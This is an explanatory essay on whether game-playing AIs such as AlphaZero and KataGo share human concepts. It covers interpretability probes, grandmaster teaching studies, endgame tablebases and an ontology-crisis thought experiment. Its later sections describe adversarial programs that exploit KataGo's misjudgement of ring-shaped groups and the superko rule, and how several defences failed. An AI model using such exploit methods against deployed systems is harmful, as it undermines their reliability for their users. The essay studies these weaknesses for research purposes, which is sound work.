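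One feature in layer 0 is active exactly on the opponent's knights. A feature in layer 14, near the output, represents the destination square of the network's top-ranked move, and 99% of its activations are on that square. Other features in the same layer respond to positions that the network evaluates as nearly won or nearly lost.

A late layer would need these things to choose a move, and people have words for all of them. A probe for knight outposts would miss them because it tests for a different concept. Human tactical ideas also persist. For example, a feature in layer 13 responds to squares from which the player's queen or rook could give check. However, Lin and colleagues selected these examples because they could interpret them, so the examples don't show what share of the late features people would understand.

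The other explanation is nonlinear storage, but a linear probe can also fail because of how its labels are defined, as happened with the board game Othello. Li and colleagues looked for the board inside a network that had learned only from lists of moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes classifying each square as black, white or empty had high error rates, while small nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, which suggested nonlinear storage. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) describes Neel Nanda's later finding that a linear probe worked if its labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white".

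The first linear probes failed because the researchers tested for a slightly different concept from the one the network represented. The network also used its internal board to make predictions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that when researchers altered this board without changing the list of moves, the network's predictions changed to match.

McGrath and colleagues avoided this mistake because they defined their concepts from the point of view of the player to move. But a subtler version of it may explain why material seems to fade. Stockfish's material term values each piece according to the position. Probes for that term do worse in AlphaZero's late layers, while probes for the plain difference in material, with fixed piece values, do better with depth. The network evidently still represents who is ahead in material, but it may assign the pieces different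 values than Stockfish does, as observers of its games had already suggested. Threats could be a similar case, because Stockfish's term combines the existence of threats with their seriousness, and probes for more specific threats do well.

### Does stronger play make concepts stranger?

Lomasov and colleagues studied a single network of a single strength, so their results can't show whether stronger players reliably have less readable concepts. If stronger players did, the points above would matter little. Comparing layer 2 with layer 15 doesn't compare a weaker player with a stronger one, because both layers take part in choosing every move. Researchers would need to apply the same probes to several networks that differ in strength.

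The snapshots of AlphaZero come close to this. The 32,000-step version won all 100 of its games against the 16,000-step version, and the 64,000-step version won 79, drew 20 and lost one against the 32,000-step version. Over the same period, most human concepts became easier to detect with probes. But later in training, probes for Stockfish's material term do worse in late layers after about 100,000 steps, and McGrath and colleagues note that AlphaZero's representation of threats also eventually becomes less correlated with Stockfish's as play improves. These exceptions are the best evidence for Lomasov and colleagues' claim, but they concern two hand-written formulas, and the probes for Stockfish's total score show no such decline.

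Later layers are also stronger in one sense. Sandmann and colleagues fed the activations at each layer of a Leela network directly into its final computation, skipping the layers in between, and used the output to pick a move. In a tournament between the resulting players, the one that stopped after layer 5 had an Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, of 993. Stopping after layer 10 gave a rating of 1082, and the full 15-layer network was rated 2268. Early layers may do badly partly because their activations aren't in the form that the final computation needs, but most of the strength clearly appears after layer 10.

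If depth and strength go together in this way, human concepts should be least useful for describing the last few layers. Sandmann and colleagues found that they still describe them fairly well. For each layer, they took the probability π(m) that the layer's player gives to each legal move m, and the change Δc(m) that the move makes to one of Stockfish 8's terms, and calculated

Σ π(m) Δc(m)

One measure is the average effect of a layer's preferred moves on a concept such as king safety. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent, while late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, which a chess teacher might call more cautious play.

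The network is sometimes too cautious. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles that the network solves at some intermediate layer but gets wrong in its final output, often because it replaces a winning sacrifice with a quiet move. When they shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that reduces the network's preference for countering threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Shifts in random directions had far less effect on a general set of puzzles.

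This is causal evidence, which McGrath and colleagues didn't have, that a human description of the late layers captures something about how they affect the choice of move. It doesn't show that the network contains Stockfish's concept of a threat, because Sandmann and colleagues derived the direction from its effect on the network's moves, not from a probe for the concept. They also think the network probably has features that don't neatly match Stockfish's terms.

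Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, varied strength while keeping every weight in the network the same. This is possible with Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes the Elo rating of the player it should imitate as one of its inputs. It has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, the components that move information between squares. Litman switched off each head in turn and measured how much the network's score for a given move changed. The average depth of the calculation behind that move is then

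Σ (layer number × change) / Σ change

with the sums running over all 128 heads. Litman applied this to forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen together. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth for a knight fork increased by 0.88 layers, and the depth for forks by other pieces increased by just over half a layer. Quiet moves and blunders also shifted, but less. So in this network, stronger play relies more on deep layers for one of the first tactics that a beginner learns. Maia-3 learned from human games and was imitating players no stronger than 2500, which means that it can't tell us what happens beyond human level. But it is a counterexample to the idea that deeper calculation is in itself less human.

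The late-layer decline therefore gives little reason to doubt that AlphaZero has many human concepts, but it shows how little anyone knows about what else the network represents. McGrath and colleagues decomposed each layer into 36 recurring patterns of activation without specifying any concepts in advance. They could interpret some of the early patterns, such as a count of how many enemy pieces can reach each square, but most of those in later layers remain unexplained. Some may be concepts that humans lack. Schut and colleagues later searched for such concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

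## Can people learn the chess concepts that only AlphaZero has?

Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to be absent from human games, and built chess puzzles around them. Four of the world's strongest players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles. After studying its solutions, they found its move in 24 of 51 new puzzles. If the result holds up, AlphaZero has concepts that human players lacked, and people can learn at least some of them. But the researchers discarded nearly all of their candidate concepts before any grandmaster saw a puzzle, so we can infer less about the rest.

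### How to search for a concept without a name

The best-known example of machine-only knowledge is move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, but one surprising move doesn't show whether there is a general idea behind it. Schut and colleagues wanted ideas that apply in many positions.

With no labels to work from, they started from the tree of continuations that AlphaZero searches before it moves. They took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and an inferior line, and recorded the network's activations after each move of both. They then looked for the list of weights v that minimises

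|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

on the condition that, after every move t,

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in the preferred and the inferior line, and v·z is a weighted sum, as in a probe. (The first sum has to exceed the second by some minimum amount, since otherwise weights of zero would do.)

Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 5, 2 and 1 after the first move of the preferred line and 2, 2 and 3 after the first move of the inferior one. The weights (1, 0, 0) separate the two lines, with sums of 5 and 2. The weights (1, 0, −1) also separate them, with sums of 4 and −1, but the first set is better under the minimisation because it uses one activation instead of two.

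Many answers fit a single pair of lines, so the researchers added more inferior lines that branch off from later points in the preferred one. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. To favour sophisticated ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

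This method can find a concept only if it is a single direction in a single layer, depends on few activations, and accounts for a whole plan by itself. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero may also store some concepts nonlinearly, and that one plan may rest on several concepts.

### What the rank comparison measures

To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games with its activations on positions from grandmasters' games. For each set, they put the activations for 17,184 positions in a table, one row per position, and calculated the table's *rank*, which is the number of independent directions in its rows. For example, the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a rank of 2 because the third is the sum of the other two.

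| | Raw input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| Highest possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last of the main layers, and layer 23 is part of the short computation that produces the move probabilities. In layer 19, the rank is about 5% higher for AlphaZero's games. The ranks of the raw input are nearly equal, so the gap doesn't seem to come from more varied positions.

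Schut and colleagues call rank an informal proxy for the number of concepts, but it is a very loose one. The difference of 412 in layer 19 doesn't mean that AlphaZero has 412 extra concepts. Nor is it the number of directions found only in AlphaZero's games, because each set of games may contain directions that the other lacks. A new concept that is the sum of two familiar directions wouldn't raise the rank, and an additional direction might have no effect on play.

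Both rows of the table also describe AlphaZero's network. The second row shows how the network represents positions from grandmaster games, not how grandmasters think about them. A player may fully understand a plan that rarely comes up in those games. The comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to where AlphaZero might have extra concepts, but only weak evidence that it has any.

### The two filters

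A vector that separates good play from bad in one position may not do so in any other. For each candidate vector, Schut and colleagues therefore collected other positions in which it separates AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one. They then tested whether these examples could teach the concept to another network.

The student was an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that understood chess but apparently not the concept. They chose the latest snapshot whose favourite move matched the finished network's in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. During training, the student adjusted its settings to reduce

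Σ p(m) log(p(m) / q(m))

where p(m) is the probability that the finished network gives to the move m, q(m) is the student's probability for it, and the sum runs over the legal moves. The sum is zero when the two networks agree completely. Afterwards the researchers counted how often the student chose the finished network's move in examples it hadn't trained on. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

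The students that trained on a concept improved more on that concept's positions than the comparison students did. Fifty passes through a small set of examples improved them as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play would have. But they also improved more on random positions, so they may partly have learned better chess in general from the examples, which could explain some of the improvement on the concept's own positions.

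The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues took a number of directions, k, from the activations for human games, combined them to imitate the concept's vector as closely as possible, and measured the squared error that remained. They did the same with k directions from AlphaZero's games. A concept's novelty score is

error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

and the concept passed if this was above zero for every k they tried. With errors of 0.30 and 0.28 it would pass, since the rule sets no minimum gap. Like the rank comparison, this filter compares games and not minds, so a concept could pass even though grandmasters know it. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty in chess is partly subjective. A candidate may be closely related to a general idea such as sacrificing a piece and still be new in how it applies to a particular arrangement of pieces.

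The teachability step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 passed both.

### Four grandmasters

The participants were all current or former world champions of some kind. jk_182, a blogger on the chess website Lichess, names them in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues don't say which player got which score.

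Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase they proposed moves. In the second they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and in the third they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts to them. A solution was correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The reported total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player apparently includes the repeats, so each player probably saw only about 24 to 32 different positions.

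| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The fourth grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before, whether the final score was 7 of 16 or 7 of 15. The preprint, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), gives the score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version lists 7 of 15, but its reported improvement of 6 percentage points also fits 7 of 16.

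The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Chance would seldom produce such a large rise, but 5 of the 11 additional solutions came from the first grandmaster. The other three went from 13 correct out of 40 to 19 out of 39, and luck could easily explain that improvement.

The results for individual concepts are weaker still. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level for 3 and fell for 2. Suppose players learned nothing and always had a 36% chance of solving a puzzle, the success rate over the whole study. With four puzzles before and four after, their score on a concept would still rise about 36% of the time, so they would appear to have learned four or five of the 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error is too small to be consistent with their own counts. Even if every rise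 and fall was as small as the totals allow, the standard error would be about 0.32. The gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

Schut and colleagues describe no control group. They could have asked other grandmasters to study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as they did with the student networks. Without that, nobody can tell whether the players learned the particular concepts or something more general. They mention that the puzzles may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, but think top players are less susceptible to this because they look for such moves anyway. Still, a player who has just scored 0 out of 12 with natural moves has an obvious reason to try unnatural ones. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

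### One concept learned and one not

A grandmaster was taught the concept that Schut and colleagues discuss in most detail, and solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards. In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a sensible central square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, Black chases it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White can therefore give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on its original square.

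In the other puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. Players normally avoid such sacrifices because they expose the king. According to Schut and colleagues, the concept "seems to exploit tactical motifs" that use the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of the player's own pieces. They concede that it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common.

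Readers of the blog post had the same difficulty. In the discussion of *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, one wondered whether something nobody can put into words is a concept or just an arbitrary mixture of information in AlphaZero's weights. Another pointed out that strong players often find moves by an intuition they can't explain. Schut and colleagues' definition fits the second reader's view, because it requires only that a learner can use the concept on new positions. But their test of this was neither large nor well controlled, so it can't replace a description of the concept.

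The preprint's example of a concept that a grandmaster did not learn is to prioritize space over material. Space is the room a player's pieces have to move in, and material is the total value of the pieces. Both ideas are standard in chess manuals, so it is very unlikely that the grandmaster failed because they were unfamiliar. The grandmaster may have found it hard to override a lifelong habit of counting pieces. But Schut and colleagues note that, in the study generally, overthinking or harder puzzles in the last phase could also have lowered scores. Four puzzles are too few to separate these explanations, so the failure is poor evidence that the concept can't be taught.

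Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in how it applies and combines familiar concepts. For example, it puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. In one position, most players would continue an attack on Black's weakened king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead begins slowly moving its pieces to the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. Schut and colleagues partly attribute the difference to people's prior beliefs about which concepts matter in which positions. They add that AlphaZero learned to play the best move, whereas people also play to exploit an opponent's tiredness or lack of time.

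If this is right, these concepts are extra only in the mild sense that they connect ideas people already have in new ways. An auditor would recognise most of what she found in the network, but she could still predict its decisions badly because she would weigh the same considerations differently.

The blogger jk_182 doubts that the grandmasters lacked any concept. Players know perfectly well that a bishop can provoke a weakening pawn move. They may have rejected the idea because they didn't see, several moves ahead, that the queen sacrifice would work. On this view AlphaZero calculates better than people and its concepts needn't be different. (Positions that only exhaustive search can solve are an extreme case of this.)

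The student networks learned to prefer AlphaZero's moves in new positions without search, so something in these positions must make the right move identifiable without calculating ahead. But a network may be able to recognise patterns that a person would have to work out move by move. If the grandmasters' improvement was real, it also suggests that calculation wasn't the only obstacle, since a few worked examples are unlikely to make a world champion calculate better. The examples could well make a player more willing to consider strange moves.

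### What the filters hide

Schut and colleagues require a concept to be teachable, so a direction in AlphaZero's activations that no student network could learn would never have reached the grandmasters, however important it was to AlphaZero's play. The study could not have shown how common such directions are.

The grandmasters' scores don't show how many of AlphaZero's extra concepts student networks can learn. If AlphaZero had 1,000 extra concepts, the networks might be able to learn 900 of them or only 20. In either case, the filter would pass only learnable concepts, the researchers would choose 13 of those, and the grandmasters might do equally well.

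The loss of 97.6% of AlphaZero's candidate concepts also doesn't show that those concepts are unteachable. Schut and colleagues attribute the loss to their choice of student, which had to agree with the finished network in fewer than 20% of the test positions. The most natural reading is that they dropped a candidate when they had no suitable student that was ignorant enough of it. Some of these candidates may have been too familiar to make a good test, and others may have been accidents of a single position rather than concepts. The figure doesn't separate either group from candidates that a student tried and failed to learn, and no person tried to learn any of the dropped candidates.

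The grandmasters could still have failed on all 13 concepts that passed the filter. A network learns by making many small adjustments to its weights, while a grandmaster had four worked examples per concept. The result is therefore some evidence that people can sometimes learn the concepts that one network can teach another.

AlphaZero probably has extra concepts as well as human ones. This counts against the strong reading of the conclusion of the argument from narrow to general AI, on which a general system would have few concepts that people lack. The practical worry behind that reading is that people won't be able to follow what the system does. The study is mildly encouraging about this, at least for experts who can see the system's solutions.

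### Later attempts to learn from machines

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes an experiment that, unlike the grandmaster study, had a comparison group. Players could use a random strategy, a short-sighted one that earned more, or an optimal one that earned the most, and later generations learned from earlier ones. Fifteen populations included machines that had found the optimal strategy. In nine of them, people in every human generation learned it. In the other six, at least one person in the generation after the machines scored highly, but later generations lost the discovery. Of the 15 all-human populations, 14 never found the strategy.

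This is much better evidence that people can learn from a machine what they rarely find for themselves. But the optimal strategy was new only to the players. The researchers could describe and recognise it, so the experiment can't show that people can learn concepts that no human has.

Professional Go is closer to that case, though nobody controlled the conditions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that after superhuman programs arrived, human players improved by breaking with traditional strategies. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured one way play has changed. They used the engine KataGo to estimate who would eventually control each point, added stones at random, and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas were affected together. From this they calculated a position's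 "tension", which is high when a single move can change the prospects of several groups.

In professional Go games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise after 2008. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, after AlphaGo beat Lee, then settled at a level higher than before but slightly below that of the engine Leela Zero. AlphaGo can't have started a rise that began eight years earlier, although weaker programs may have contributed. The players' simpler habits, such as how far they play from the previous move, didn't shift towards those of a mixed group of engines, so the players weren't just copying where engines put their stones. They could still have memorised whole sequences without understanding them. Their errors also still mount as fights accumulate in the middle of the game.

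*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) cites the grandmaster study as showing that AlphaZero's concepts were "alien, but learnable", and argues that people need new words for machine concepts. "Alien" is a strong word for new combinations of space, material and king safety, and "learnable" applies at most to some of the concepts that passed the filters. But a shared vocabulary would make better tests possible. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a machine could teach a person a chess concept in conversation, with examples and quizzes. The person would then predict how strongly the concept is present in new positions, without having to find the best move. A player who understood the concept but miscalculated the queen sacrifice would pass that test but would have failed the puzzle in Schut and colleagues' study.

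## Do fixed rules and a closed domain keep an AI's concepts human?

Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's extra concepts are mostly new combinations of ideas that chess players already have. This may be because the fixed rules of chess force any strong player to think about the game roughly as people do. If so, the human concepts in AlphaZero provide very little evidence about AI in general.

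Closed rules fix the basic objects of a game, such as the pieces, the squares and what counts as a win, but they don't ensure that an AI's ideas about strategy match human ones. In Go, which is as closed as chess, people can beat superhuman programs because the programs misjudge a kind of position that novices can easily learn to handle.

### What a closed domain fixes

Every chess position is an arrangement of familiar pieces on 64 squares, plus a few facts such as whose turn it is. A bishop moves diagonally in AlphaZero's last training game, just as it did in the first. The goal, checkmate, is also defined in terms of these pieces and squares, as a particular relation between a king and the pieces attacking it.

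The rules of chess define a bishop by how it can move. AlphaZero might learn that bishops are worth more than people thought, but it couldn't discover that they are really something else, because a bishop has no underlying nature beyond what the rules define.

The physical world does have deeper levels. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible, which Yudkowsky has used to explain what he calls the ontology identification problem. Suppose the AI's model describes the world as a list of atoms and the bonds between them. Its goal could then be to maximise

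U(s) = the number of carbon atoms in s that have bonds to four other carbon atoms

where s is a state of the world as the model describes it. Later the AI adopts a better physics, whose basic items are smaller particles. A state s′ of the new model is a list of those particles. It contains no entries for carbon atoms or bonds, so U(s′) has no value.

An agent that upgrades or replaces its ontology may find that its original goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan to achieve the goal. One solution is a function T that translates each state s′ of the new model into a state of the old one. The AI could then maximise U(T(s′)), where U is its original utility function.

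However, more than one translation will fit. The old model had a single kind of carbon atom, but in the new one carbon nuclei can have six, seven or eight neutrons. One translation might count all of them as carbon, and another only the most common kind. The two would agree almost perfectly about ordinary diamonds but would be mismatched off-distribution, where an AI that used the second might put a lot of effort into replacing the other atoms.

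People have been through the same change of physics, and jewellers could still easily recognise diamonds afterwards. A new ontology therefore needn't destroy an old concept. We don't know whether an AI would carry the concept over as people did, and AlphaZero provides no evidence either way, because a chess program never needs a translation like T.

However, the rules of chess define only a small part of chess players' vocabulary. They define bishops and checkmate, but not king safety or knight outposts. Players need those ideas because they can't calculate every game to its end. The rules determine which positions are winning, but each player has to find some way to estimate whether a given position is one of them.

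### Perfect play that nobody can explain

For positions with only a few pieces left, computers have no need to estimate. An *endgame tablebase* lists all such positions, with the result of each under perfect play. A program builds the list backwards from checkmate. If D(p) is the number of turns until mate, counting both players' turns, then D is 0 for a player who is already checkmated. For other positions,

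D(p) = 1 + the smallest D(q), if at least one move leads to a position q that is lost for the opponent

D(p) = 1 + the largest D(q), if there are legal moves and all of them lead to positions q that are won for the opponent

The winner takes the quickest route and the loser the slowest. Positions that never receive a number are draws. The procedure does not use the concepts of a plan or king safety.

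In 2012, researchers at Moscow State University completed tablebases for positions with up to seven pieces. In one of these positions, White has a queen and a knight against a rook, a bishop and a knight, and the quickest forced mate takes 545 moves. (In a tournament Black could claim a draw long before that, because of a rule about 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.)

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern and the researcher David Manheim have disagreed about what such positions show. Manheim suggested that people can mostly understand even a superhuman player such as AlphaZero because it is still playing chess. Gwern replied that tablebases are "just plain inscrutable". He argued that any feeling of understanding a mate in 50 as one plays it out is largely an illusion, because the moves depend on the entire tree of possible continuations and have no small, self-contained reason such as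 a knight fork. He compared them to the billionth digit of pi, which probably has no explanation that even an arbitrarily intelligent mind could grasp.

Manheim answered that this is exhaustive search, not greater intelligence. As he understands it, computers outperform people in endgames by memorising results or looking further ahead, not by having better judgement. He thinks the difference matters most in fields with far more options than chess, such as the design of viruses or tiny machines. If good designs are like tablebase wins, even a superintelligence would need an exhaustive search to find them, and there are too many options for that. If they are more like AlphaGo's move 37, it might find them by a kind of insight that people can't follow.

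Manheim is right that a tablebase is a poor example of alien concepts. It is a list of answers, and if Gwern is right that the answers have no shorter explanation, there is no concept behind them for people to lack. But nobody has shown that no shorter explanation exists. Another participant in the discussion suggested that there may be an elegant way of looking at these endgames, and that no AI has yet been able to write the textbook explaining it. One could test whether a shorter explanation exists by training a small network on some of a tablebase's positions and checking its answers on the rest. If it did well, it would have found regularities that take up much less space than the table, and some of those might be concepts that people lack.

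A complete solution can be very clear without explaining anything. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes solution trees, which give a winning reply to every defence, as a clear way to present perfect play. Someone with such a tree always knows what to do next but may have no way to summarise it. Go players can summarise the tree for some problems because they can see that moves outside a certain area don't affect whether a group of stones survives, which lets them ignore most of the tree.

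Tablebases also count against the idea that a closed domain keeps play understandable. A program can work backwards from checkmate only because it has a complete list of positions and rules that never change, and an open domain such as nursing has neither.

### How people can beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player captures an enemy group by occupying all its liberties. Players call a group "alive" if the opponent can't capture it when it is defended well. The rules determine whether a group is alive, even if they never mention life.

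In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an attacking program by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and during its search it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It trained first against an early, weaker version of KataGo, then against stronger versions that searched more.

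The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules KataGo used, a few hopeless stones the attacker had left in KataGo's territory stopped that territory from counting. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones before scoring. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

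They trained a second attacker against this protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. KataGo builds a large group that closes into a ring, usually around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside, fills its liberties and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

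| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 steps | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million steps | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million steps | 50 | 72% |

These results are for KataGo without the protection against early passing. Wang and colleagues estimate that this version is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 steps per move. More search helps, but it isn't a practical fix because ten million steps take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

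The attacker loses to amateurs, and training it took only about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied its games and then used the same strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Since a person could learn the strategy and apply it in new games, the weakness can't be limited to one memorised sequence of moves.

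### Which concept has gone wrong?

The simplest interpretation is that KataGo's concept of a living group differs from the human one in positions unlike most of those it trained on. In ordinary games, its network judges very accurately which groups will survive. But rings are rare in self-play, and its judgements about them differ from human ones.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, has proposed an explanation. Networks like KataGo's work mostly by combining information from neighbouring points, so they may learn a local procedure for judging groups that works for almost every shape except a ring. As a rough illustration, suppose the network goes from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties to a running total. In a row of four stones with 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties, the total is 4, which is correct. If the four stones formed a ring, the count would continue from the last stone back to the first,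 and a second lap would bring it to 8. A group close to capture would then look safe. Nobody has shown that KataGo's network does this particular sum, but a procedure like it could succeed in nearly every training game, so training would do little to replace it.

Wang and colleagues looked inside the network by comparing its activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few groups differed strongly in layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same groups in a similar way. This suggests where to look for the fault, but they didn't alter those activations to see whether the mistake disappeared.

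The comparison also complicates a stronger claim by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, that leading Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn", which would mean the programs lack the concept of a ring. Tseng and colleagues infer this from how the programs play, but the activations in layer 26 change when a ring closes. The network may register rings and still wrongly evaluate whether they are alive.

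### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and later increased the share to a few tenths of a percent. Wang and colleagues' attacker won none of 50 games against a newer network. After further training against such networks, it won 47% of 400 games, still by capturing rings.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the latest attacker. In the other, they trained a new Go program that used a transformer, which can connect distant parts of the board directly. If local processing caused the weakness, the transformer might have avoided it.

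| Defence | Attack | Defender's search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 steps | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 steps | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 steps | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 steps | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 steps | 81% |
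| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 steps | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. The nine-round version reliably beat the earlier attackers, and the newly trained attacker's success rate against it fell from 81% to 4% when the defended version searched 4,096 steps per move. But each defence failed against some new variant of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues report that, to a person, these variants differ only subtly and are about equally easy to defend against. What the networks learned about one variant, however, didn't carry over smoothly to the next.

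Wu is less impressed by the variety of attacks. Ring positions differ in the size of the ring, the space inside it, the liberties of the groups around it and much else, and an attacker needs only one combination that the network handles badly. Fights between large groups are difficult even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. On this view, KataGo has to learn many separate skills and has seen too few examples of most of them.

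This may well explain how the network learns, but the network still differs from human players. A person who understands capture can apply the same idea to a ring as to any other group. If a network needs separate practice for each variation, its concept of life applies to fewer cases than the human one, even if more practice would eventually add the missing cases.

The transformer's defeat shows that local processing can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely remaining cause, because a program that meets only copies of itself may never explore positions that it misjudges. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that self-play isn't the only remaining cause. Ju and colleagues trained a conventional network on a million games between strong human players, and the original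 ring attacker still beat it in 70% of games. These games started from positions that already contained a ring, and the network was much weaker than the latest KataGo, so it might have lost some of them anyway. Still, human games may contain too few rings to teach a network about them.

Ju and colleagues had more success with a network that alternates between conventional and transformer layers. The attacker beat it in only 24% of games. They also fitted a probe to each network to predict the outcome of a *ladder*, a zigzag chase across the board that beginners learn early. The probe was right 59% of the time for the conventional network and 80% for the mixed one, on a test in which half of the chases succeeded. But Ju and colleagues used only the original ring attacker. The mixed network hasn't yet been tested against new attackers, which beat Tseng and colleagues' defences even though those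 had done well against old ones.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed these attacks among the known flaws of Go programs in December 2025. In July 2026, the KataGo project released its first official version with transformer networks, and in August it began switching its main training run to them. In its public log, the project describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient but reports no results against ring attacks.

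### A rule that the network ignores

The "gift" attack depends on the *superko* rule rather than on a ring. The rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones in a shape where KataGo would normally capture one back. Superko forbids that recapture, so an attacking group that had seemed dead survives.

The network's input includes the superko rule and a grid marking the moves the rule currently forbids. But when Wu changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. He suspects the network has overgeneralised. The rule almost never matters, and the same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games because the moves come in a different order.

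This looks like an unused concept, at least in these positions. The failure is more surprising than the one with rings, because superko is a rule of the game, not a strategic idea that players have to work out. An AI in a closed domain can therefore be given a rule in full and still not take it into account in its judgement. KataGo still can't break the rule, since the software rejects illegal moves. The fault is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the mistake about rings.

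### Which kinds of divergence remain possible

A closed domain does prevent one kind of change, because its basic objects can't turn out to be something else. AlphaZero therefore can't run into the diamond-making AI's problem. A network trained in a closed domain is also unlikely to lack some concepts. If it couldn't tell bishops from knights, it would predict games badly, and training would keep correcting it.

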